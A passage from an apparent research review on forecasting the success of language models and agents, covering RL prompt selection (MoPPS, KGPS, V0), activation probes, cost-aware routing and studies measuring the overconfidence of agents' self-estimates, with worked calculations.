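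Yao and colleagues argue that scores don't need to be calibrated to choose the best of several runs at one task. The scores only have to rank the runs correctly, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. But an agent deciding whether to accept a task has no other runs to compare, so it also needs the score's absolute value to be right.

Some critics predict failure during a run, while others judge the run after it ends. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports both AUROC and calibration for a critic that triggers interventions mid-run. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge finished coding runs. Before training, the model classified nearly every failed run as correct. On more than 43,000 test runs, its accuracy reached 66% after training on examples and 78% after further reinforcement learning. Because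 the model sees the whole run, these results measure how well it checks finished work rather than how well it forecasts success.

Liu and colleagues weight the success prediction by its accuracy during training. They compare its Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the current batch's success rate. If 30% of the samples come from successful runs, the constant forecast scores 0.21. A predictor that scores 0.105 has half that error, so the first factor in its weight is 0.5. The method multiplies this by explained variance, the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. If that is also 0.5, the prediction gets a quarter of its full weight. A predictor no better than the constant forecast gets no weight.

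They introduced this safeguard after testing ordinary PPO critics on household tasks and WebShop. Near the end of a task, the critics ranked actions better than chance, but their accuracy fell towards chance when many steps remained. Explained variance also fell, meaning the critics predicted the eventual result less well. They were least reliable when the most steps remained, as is the case for a forecast made before the first action.

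## Can success on a single prompt be predicted before the model answers?

Forecasts made before the first action are easiest to study when the task is a single question and answer. For example, a language model reads a maths problem and writes its reasoning and a final answer, which a program compares with the correct one. The prompt specifies both the starting state and the goal, so if the limit on response length is fixed, the probability of success depends only on the prompt and the policy.

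Single prompts usually break only one of the five conditions that real agent tasks tend to break. The policy isn't fixed, because the model is still in training. Single prompts are also simpler than agent tasks because the model receives no new information once it starts writing. An agent that books flights may fail because the airline's database returns something unexpected, and experiments on single prompts can't show how well a forecast allows for that.

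### Why even odds are best for training

Researchers built most of these forecasts to reduce the computation needed for training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If the answers are all correct or all incorrect, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With eight answers, this happens 1% of the time at a success rate of 0.5, 43% of the time at 0.1 and 92% of the time at 0.01.

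A short calculation shows how the learning signal depends on the success rate $p$. A correct answer has a reward $1-p$ above average and occurs with probability $p$. A wrong answer has a reward $p$ below average and occurs with probability $1-p$. If $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average changes to the model's parameters that would make correct and wrong answers more likely, the average update is

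$$p(1-p)\,(g_{\text{right}}-g_{\text{wrong}})$$

The variance of a single update is also roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the squared signal divided by the variance is too, as long as the difference in brackets stays about the same size. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.01. Curriculum methods use goals of intermediate difficulty for the same reason.

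In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit of $4Np(1-p)$ on this ratio for $N$ answers when $p$ is below 1/4 or above 3/4. In September 2025 they added a notice that the preprint contains an issue that could change its results, so the exact limit is uncertain. The calculation above doesn't depend on it. They also counted how many prompts are useless for training. Out of 1,000 problems from a common training set, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters failed all 50 attempts on about 34%, and a model with 7 billion did so on 26%.

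### A running estimate for each prompt

Dynamic Sampling, a standard way to avoid useless prompts, has the model answer many candidate prompts several times each and discards those it gets all right or all wrong. This is accurate but uses a lot of compute, because the model writes many answers that are never used. *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the extra answers with a forecast. Its method, MoPPS, keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate and updates it whenever the prompt comes up in training.

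The distribution is a Beta distribution with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work like counts of successes and failures. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the estimated chance of success. Both counts start at 1, so the first estimate is 0.5. If the model then gets 2 of 8 answers right, the counts become 3 and 7 and the estimate drops to 0.3.

Suppose the model improves and later gets 6 of 8 right on the same prompt. Simple addition would give 9 and 9, an estimate of 0.5, although half of the evidence comes from an older and weaker policy. MoPPS therefore shrinks the old counts towards their starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ before adding $s$ successes out of $k$ answers:

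$$\alpha\leftarrow\lambda\alpha+(1-\lambda)\alpha_0+s,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\lambda\beta+(1-\lambda)\beta_0+(k-s)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the counts become 8 and 6 and the estimate is 0.57. To choose the next prompts, MoPPS draws a random success rate from each candidate's distribution and takes the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. A prompt with little data has a wide distribution, so MoPPS sometimes picks it even if its mean is far from 0.5.

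In tests on maths, number puzzles and geometry, the rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates rose during training and settled above 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 62.2% with MoPPS, 62.4% with Dynamic Sampling and 59.3% with random prompts. MoPPS used 287,000 training answers, a quarter as many as Dynamic Sampling. When Qu and colleagues measured every prompt's success rate at the start and never updated the estimates, training went well early on but accuracy fell later.

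They also prove a limit on the estimation error, but it guarantees very little. With eight answers per prompt, the allowance for sampling noise alone is 0.48 at 95% confidence, which is almost as large as the maximum error of 0.5 from always guessing 0.5.

In MoPPS, if a prompt goes unused for 100 training steps, its distribution stays the same, even though the policy may have changed a lot. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this problem with a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Its method, KGPS, tracks each prompt's success rate in log-odds, $\psi=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and keeps a variance $P$ that measures how uncertain the estimate is.

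At every training step, KGPS adds an amount $Q$ to the variance of every prompt, used or not, and $Q$ is larger when the last update changed the policy more. When new answers arrive for a prompt, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the observed log-odds $\psi_{\text{obs}}$:

$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi+K(\psi_{\text{obs}}-\psi),\qquad P\leftarrow(1-K)P$$

Here $R=1/[kp(1-p)]$ is the noise in $k$ answers, calculated from the current estimate of $p$. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 with a variance of 0.5, and each training step adds 0.2 to the variance. If the model gets 6 of 8 answers right after one step, the estimate rises to 0.55. If ten steps have passed since the prompt was last used, the same result raises it to 0.67, because the filter gives the old estimate less weight.

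KGPS picks the prompts with the highest average value of $p(1-p)$ over the whole distribution. Growing uncertainty raises this average for a prompt that once looked impossible, so KGPS eventually tries the prompt again.

Zhu and colleagues compared predicted and observed success rates while training a small model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The average error was about 0.15 for KGPS and 0.40 for MoPPS. KGPS was close to the best possible score, because each observed rate comes from eight answers, and even a perfect forecast would be off by about 0.14 on a prompt the model had a 50% chance of solving. MoPPS did surprisingly badly. If the observed rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of about 0.28. Some of MoPPS's error comes from the random draws. The comparison was also made by the developers of KGPS, and each method was scored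 on the prompts it had chosen.

The rank correlation for KGPS was between 0.75 and 0.85. With the same number of answers for each method, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 51.7% on six maths benchmarks after training with KGPS, 50.1% with MoPPS and 47.9% with random prompts. In a separate test, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.6% when Zhu and colleagues kept $Q$ constant, so better tracking of the policy seems to help.

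Neither method can give a specific estimate for a prompt the model has never tried. MoPPS starts every new prompt at 0.5, and KGPS needs a full pass through the training set before it starts choosing prompts. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) groups prompts that have similar representations inside the model and uses the result on one prompt to update the estimates for its group. The paper also reports that choosing prompts by difficulty alone isn't enough for good performance after training, because the chosen prompts may cover too few kinds of problem or have little to do with the final test.

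### A value model that reads past results

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts success on new prompts with a value model that needs no retraining when the policy changes. The model's input includes a sample of the policy's recent results, so a stronger policy shows up as better results in the input. By contrast, MAGELLAN, the competence estimator of Gaven and colleagues, keeps up with its agent by continually updating its weights.

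V0 forecasts success on a new prompt using 256 earlier prompts, each marked as a success or a failure. A ready-made text model with 600 million parameters turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers. A small network called the adapter, the only part trained for this task, converts these numbers into a fixed set of features, so that every prompt becomes a table row with the same columns. TabPFN, a network that other researchers trained to fill in missing table entries, then compares the new row with the 256 rows whose results are known and outputs a probability of success.

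The training data came from three language models, saved at about 247 points each during reinforcement learning on maths problems. Ten answers per prompt from each saved version gave an estimate of its success rate. V0 could have reduced its training error by learning that versions with good records usually succeed, without using the new prompt. To discourage this, a quarter of the training loss comes from pairs of prompts given to the same version, one a success and one a failure. This part of the loss depends only on the difference between V0's scores for the two prompts, so raising both by the same amount doesn't reduce it.

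The results depend heavily on whether V0 has seen the prompts before:

| | Prompts seen in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of V0 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.69–0.71 |
| AUROC of an ordinary value model | 0.83–0.90 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Mean squared error of V0 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Mean squared error of an ordinary value model | 0.10–0.14 | 0.27–0.58 |

Each range covers the three language models. The ordinary value model had the same architecture as the policy and continued training alongside it. On new prompts it was close to guessing, and its squared error was larger than that of a constant forecast of 0.5, which can't exceed 0.25. V0 did better, but its squared error of 0.14 to 0.17 means it typically missed the true rate by about 40 percentage points. Noise from measuring that rate with only ten answers explains at most 0.025 of the squared error.

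V0 also transferred to other policies and question sets. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that its AUROC stayed stable from early versions of a policy to later ones, from weaker models to stronger ones, and from the maths training set to harder maths and general science questions. In another test, V0 predicted which of two saved versions would do better on the same new prompt, and it was right 80% to 90% of the time. This test is easier than it seems, because the version with the better overall record is usually the right choice.

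A forecast this uncertain can still be useful if it is combined with a few real attempts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, use it to estimate a prompt's average reward, which GRPO normally gets from the group of answers. Rewards here are 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. V0 first predicts the average reward $V$. The policy then writes a small number of answers, $k$, with average reward $\bar v$, and the method combines the two:

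$$\hat\mu=w\bar v+(1-w)V,\qquad w=\frac{D}{D+1/k},\qquad D=\max\!\Big(0,\ (\bar v-V)^2-\frac1k\Big)$$

The term $1/k$ is the largest variance that sampling noise can give the average of $k$ answers. If the forecast and the answers differ by no more than this noise could explain, $D$ is 0 and the method uses only the forecast. For example, if V0 predicts a success rate of 60% and the policy gets 2 of 4 answers right, the estimate stays at 60%. But if V0 predicts 80% and all four answers are wrong, $w$ is 0.90 and the estimate falls to 8%.

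In the second case, the method can also request more answers. It continues as long as each new answer is expected to lower the estimated squared error by more than a set amount. A fifth answer, for example, would lower it from 0.23 to 0.18. With four answers, the method keeps the forecast unless it differs from the observed success rate by more than 25 percentage points, so it catches large errors but misses moderate ones.

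Training with V0.5 was faster than with GRPO on six maths benchmarks, and the final results were more than 10% better on some of them. This is evidence that the combined estimate is useful, but only the forecast $V$ is made before the model answers.

### Reading the model's activations

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. The activations at the last token of the prompt contain information about the whole question and are available before the model starts to answer. A linear probe predicts success from a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to recorded successes and failures.

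In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a simple probe. They averaged a model's activations on questions it answered correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is the position of its activations along this line. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, fitting the probe on general trivia and applying it unchanged to other subjects.

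With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.88 on which country a city is in, and 0.77 on Olympic medals. A classifier trained for comparison on a general-purpose numerical encoding of each question's text did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but worse on cities and people's birth years for all six. So the activations seem to contain information about what the particular model knows that the text alone doesn't provide. The probe needed only 160 questions for robust results.

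The probe failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Adding more trivia questions didn't help. A probe fitted to GSM8K did reasonably well, so the models' activations contain some signal about success at word problems, but it differs from the signal for factual recall. An agent that uses such a probe therefore needs recorded results for the kind of task it is about to attempt.

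In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths and programming. They used seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high length. The maths problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two competitions, AMC and AIME, and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS answered each problem 5 times, and the smaller Qwen-based models answered each one 50 times. The MATH data included 6,000 problems for training, 1,500 for choosing the settings and 5,000 for the final test.

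They fitted a separate probe for every layer and for each of the last few tokens before the answer, then kept the one that did best on the validation problems. They also trained two baselines that never look inside the model. One uses word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words, and the other uses only the number of words in the prompt. These are the AUROC figures for maths, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025:

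| Model and target | Problems solved | Activations | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one answer | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one answer | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, majority of five | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
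| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The activations usually gave the best predictions, though question length worked better for one small model. On programming problems, word frequencies were nearly as good as the activations. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, word frequencies scored 0.86 and the activations 0.91. For a DeepSeek model, word frequencies were slightly ahead, at 0.83 against 0.81. Much of what the probes detect in programming may therefore be the type of problem.

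### Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

The last three rows of the table matter most for agents. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Today's agents nearly always reason at length, so the higher figures for models that answer quickly probably overstate how well an agent's success can be predicted.

One explanation is that more of the result now depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet when the probe reads its activations. Another is that longer reasoning solves the predictably hard problems, leaving failures that are closer to bad luck. The baselines fit both explanations. Word frequencies lost 0.10 and length lost 0.16, about as much as the activations, so the question itself became a poorer guide to success. On LiveCodeBench, where longer reasoning raised the success rate only from 77% to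 79%, the probe's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.71 to 0.69.

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still there but in a more complicated form. At high reasoning, a small neural network reading the same activations reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This is weak evidence, because the network did slightly worse than the linear probe at medium reasoning. The averages also include AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS solved 28 of them at high reasoning, so the AUROC on that set depends on two failures.

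The fall doesn't depend on those two problems. On 2,975 AMC problems, the rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the success rate dropped from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high. The neural network's correlation was lower and dropped from 0.44 to 0.11. At every reasoning level, a linear probe could predict how hard human students found the same problems, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.84. The model's activations still reflected human difficulty even as that difficulty became a poor guide to the model's own failures.

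### Routing questions between models

Even a modest forecast can save money when several models are available. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each of five options its own probe: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning levels. The router sends each question to the option with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i(x)-\lambda c_i$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance of success on question $x$, $c_i$ is the average cost scaled from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their chances on an easy question are 90% and 95%, the scores are 0.89 and 0.85, so the cheap model gets it. On a hard question with chances of 30% and 70%, the scores are 0.29 and 0.60, and the expensive model gets it.

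On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high reasoning for about 70% less money. On AIME 2025, it matched the best model's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, it sent questions to a small maths model that was as accurate as GPT-OSS at high reasoning and cost about a seventh as much. The GSM8K result doesn't require predictions for individual questions, because comparing the models' average scores would lead to the same choice.

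The 70% figure is the best result Lugoloobi and colleagues got by varying $\lambda$, which a user would have to choose before seeing the results. The router also works because its mistakes cost little. Sending an easy question to an expensive model wastes a little money, and many questions are easy enough for several of the models. When the probes were less accurate, the router did much worse than one that knew in advance which models would succeed.

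### Tests on multi-step agents

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested similar predictors on agents that use tools over many steps. Their data contained several attempts by the same agent at the same task. As before, a forecast made from the prompt alone can compare tasks but can't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

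Forecasts that only separate easy tasks from hard ones can still have a high AUROC. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fixed one software issue in 9 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 10. Forecasting 0.9 for every attempt at the first issue and 0.1 for every attempt at the second gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, although these forecasts don't indicate which attempts at either issue will fail.

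Past results also predicted success well on long tasks. On LiveClawBench, a set of 134 agent tasks in ten domains attempted by 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted each run from the same model's other attempts at the same task. Although there were usually only about two other attempts, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.89 and a Brier score of 0.10. Always forecasting the overall success rate would give a Brier score of 0.24.

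They also used Beta distributions like those in MoPPS to choose which coding task an agent should attempt next, starting from another model's record. If the other model had solved a task 7 times out of 10, the success and failure counts would start at 8 and 4. With a fixed budget of tokens, choosing tasks this way solved more of them than stopping runs that looked unpromising. However, the method was given the average number of tokens each task takes, which a new user wouldn't know in advance.

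Predictions from the text of a task were less consistent. A software issue's word frequencies and repository name gave an AUROC of only 0.60 and 0.62 on two large collections of coding runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier model by Ge and colleagues that reached 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified from the problem statement alone, and 0.84 when it also used other features of the task. The agents and tasks differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the better predictor.

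Most tests of agents' activations have begun after the agent starts acting. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains linear probes to separate success from failure at each step of a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether probes on the activations of two open models, read after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns of a coding task, could distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. The probes did little better than chance, though for one model the test was too small to reliably detect an AUROC below about 0.55. Because the study compared attempts at the same task, it doesn't show how well a probe could compare different tasks before the first turn.

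Repeated attempts also show the limit on how accurate a forecast from the starting prompt could be. One of the two open models attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each, and on 297 of them all ten attempts had the same result. On LiveClawBench, about 70% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between model-task pairs, and the other 30% came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same task. Predicting each pair's exact success rate would therefore still give a Brier score of about 0.07 on those runs.

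## How accurately do language-model agents state their own chances?

The easiest way to get a forecast is to ask the model for its chances, which requires no training and no access to its activations. Kadavath and colleagues studied an early form of this self-knowledge in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", to measure whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. Kaddour and colleagues extend the idea from questions to tasks with P(IS), the probability that "I succeed".

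P(IS), the probability that an agent will succeed at a task, is harder to estimate than the probability that a model knows a fact such as the capital of France. Knowing a fact depends on what the model learned in training. Fixing a bug also depends on which files the agent opens, what its commands return and whether it notices its own mistakes, and none of this has happened yet when it makes its forecast.

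### Short programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, each short enough to solve in one reply. They tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Each model estimated its percentage chance of solving each task in one attempt, then wrote the code in a separate conversation. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be a serious mistake.

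Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts contained some information about which tasks they could solve. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four general benchmarks. Among Claude models, each more capable model was less overconfident, and AUROC appeared to rise with ability. GPT and Llama models showed no trend in either. AUROC started low among the Claude models, though, and most of them still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

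Falling overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because a model can become less overconfident just by getting better at programming. A model that forecasts 80% for every task is overconfident by 40 points if it solves 40% of them and by 20 points if it solves 60%, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The apparent rise in AUROC is therefore the more interesting part of the Claude trend, since a model that gives every task the same forecast can't raise its AUROC by solving more tasks.

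### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their own record and whether they act on their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues built the nine-contract sequences from 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each contract was either solvable or not, which gives $2^9=512$ possible patterns, and each model worked through all of them. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, got a slightly modified set. A model that accepts or declines every contract breaks even on average, while a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract offered.

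This selection should make forecasting easier than usual because it leaves out the other 676 tasks. Those include many that only some models solved, which are probably the hardest to predict.

After accepting a contract, the model wrote the code and learned whether it had passed. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as its failures accumulated. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, barely changed its forecasts and continued to earn about nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

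Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more by becoming more selective about which contracts it accepted. Its AUROC, which measures how well its forecasts separate solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, did not improve. Suppose a success earns $1 and a failure loses $1. A model forecasts 90% on half its tasks and 70% on the rest, but the true success rates are 70% and 30%. It breaks even if it accepts every contract, and earns an average of 40 cents per contract if it accepts only those it forecasts at 90%. Its forecasts are equally inflated in both cases. In the experiment, every model's average forecast stayed above the true success rate of 50%, even after up to eight contracts.

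Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the decisions were rational given the forecasts. For each level of profit $w$, they found the cut-off $p_T$ that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A rational agent whose forecast is exactly at the cut-off doesn't mind whether it accepts or declines, so if $u(w)$ is how much it values having $w$ dollars,

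$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

A 70% cut-off means that losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. By this measure, every model was risk-averse at every level of profit.

The test supports a modest kind of rationality. Barkan and colleagues check that $u$ rises with profit, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so the real test is whether the cut-offs are consistent. The models also wrote the forecast and the decision together on one line, which makes the two more likely to agree. The result still helps explain the losses, because the models mostly acted sensibly on forecasts that were too high.

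Aversion to risk can make up for overconfidence. If tasks with a forecast of 75% succeed only half the time, 75% is the most profitable cut-off. An agent that refuses anything below 75% would look too cautious by its own forecasts but would decide correctly.

### Forecasts during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. They tested five OpenAI set-ups and five Claude set-ups, four of them with reasoning turned on. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of fixing the issue within its remaining calls, so even the first estimate came after one action. The instructions said that the test measured the accuracy of these estimates, not success at the task.

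Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on issues they would eventually fix. But their confidence also rose slowly on issues they would fail to fix, and by the later steps AUROC had dropped below its starting value. AUROC recovered for several Sonnet models when the experimenters asked them to reflect on the finished work. Of the ten set-ups, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first call.

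Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend, with confidence falling as the agent worked. They had a second agent, built on the same model, read the first agent's work a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through and estimate its chance of success. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, although the true success rate was 27%. Estimates fell on 97% of tasks with Claude and 71% with GPT-5.2-Codex, but by nearly the same amount whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. The prompts may explain some of the difference between the studies, since Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer to look for signs of confusion.

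In the research tasks of Li and colleagues, an agent's early confidence was often about an approach it later dropped. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches, even though the fourth produced a useful lead. It then jumped to 85% when the agent opened the right person's Wikipedia page. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

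This may also explain why confidence at the end was so much more useful in their tests than in those of Kaddour and colleagues. A web page can confirm that a candidate matches every clue, but a patch that looks right may still fail tests that the agent can't see.

### Before and after writing a patch

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models that were current at the start of 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, comparing forecasts with reviews of finished work. These tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, and the average solution changes 107 lines in about four files.

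Before execution, the assessing agent had only the task description and read access to the repository. After execution, it also saw the proposed patch and could explore the code with the patch applied. A third version had the same information but was told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
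| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

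The estimates were far too high in every case. All nine Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The best was 0.26, for Claude looking for bugs. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could barely differ between easy tasks and hard ones.

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the patch than after an ordinary review, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before seeing the patch, the assessing agent gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the work depended on an exact internal name it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch that turned out to fail.

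But 100 tasks are too few to establish that forecasts are better than reviews. The 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex are 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and 0.46 to 0.70 for reviews. For Claude, they are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Halving the width of these intervals would take about 400 tasks. The agreement among the three models is suggestive, but if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would still all point the same way a quarter of the time.

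A second opinion from a different model would not have helped much. Before execution, the three models agreed on success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. In a smaller test with 25 patches per comparison, the models overrated both their own patches and each other's, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the high estimates. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

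### Looking for bugs and rescaling

Looking for bugs can improve calibration by leading the agent to real faults, so that it lowers its estimates mainly for bad patches. On one task, the agent had to make a library website include a new identifier in its search results, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

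It can also make the agent more pessimistic about everything. This still improves calibration when most estimates are too high, but it doesn't help the agent tell good patches from bad ones. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on patches that worked and patches that didn't:

| | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
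| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The fall was almost uniform for GPT-5.2-Codex, and its AUROC didn't improve. Gemini and Claude seem to have found some real faults, but there were so few successes that their differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The extra checking raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

If the main problem is that all the estimates are too high, a formula can lower them for almost nothing. Platt scaling, the S-shaped correction mentioned earlier, replaces a raw estimate $x$ with

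$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the recorded successes and failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this brought the ECE of ordinary reviews down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs. The instruction to look for bugs lowers the estimates by whatever amount the agent happens to choose, while the formula lowers them by the amount that the results require.

An ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because the fitted curve probably gives every patch a figure close to the overall success rate of 35%. The best-fitting curve is almost flat when estimates barely distinguish successes from failures. The 0.01 is also probably too optimistic, because Kaddour and colleagues don't report testing the curve on separate tasks. On 100 new tasks, even a constant forecast at exactly the true success rate would have an average ECE of about 0.04 by chance alone.

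The correction can still save money. Under the dollar contracts, an agent that solves 35 of 100 tasks loses $30 if it accepts them all, and nothing if its corrected forecasts lead it to decline them. But the correction requires a new record of results whenever the model or the kind of task changes.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs rescaling before it can be treated as a probability. It found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it compared, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the agents of Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident before any code was written. Another remedy is to train the model to state more accurate probabilities, as Hathidara does.

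### Models tested in the second half of 2026

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies shapes using calculus (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They asked for conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, with an estimated probability for each. The model then worked on them until September 1, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

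Khaitan and colleagues removed eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty or unclear statements. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs checked in the Lean proof language:

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast was 62% and the success rate was 10%, for an ECE of 0.51. The AUROC was 0.71, higher than any of the figures from Kaddour and colleagues, but with only nine successes its margin of error is roughly ±0.2. Some of the solved problems were also closely related (two were solved by one argument and three by another), so they count as fewer than nine independent tests.

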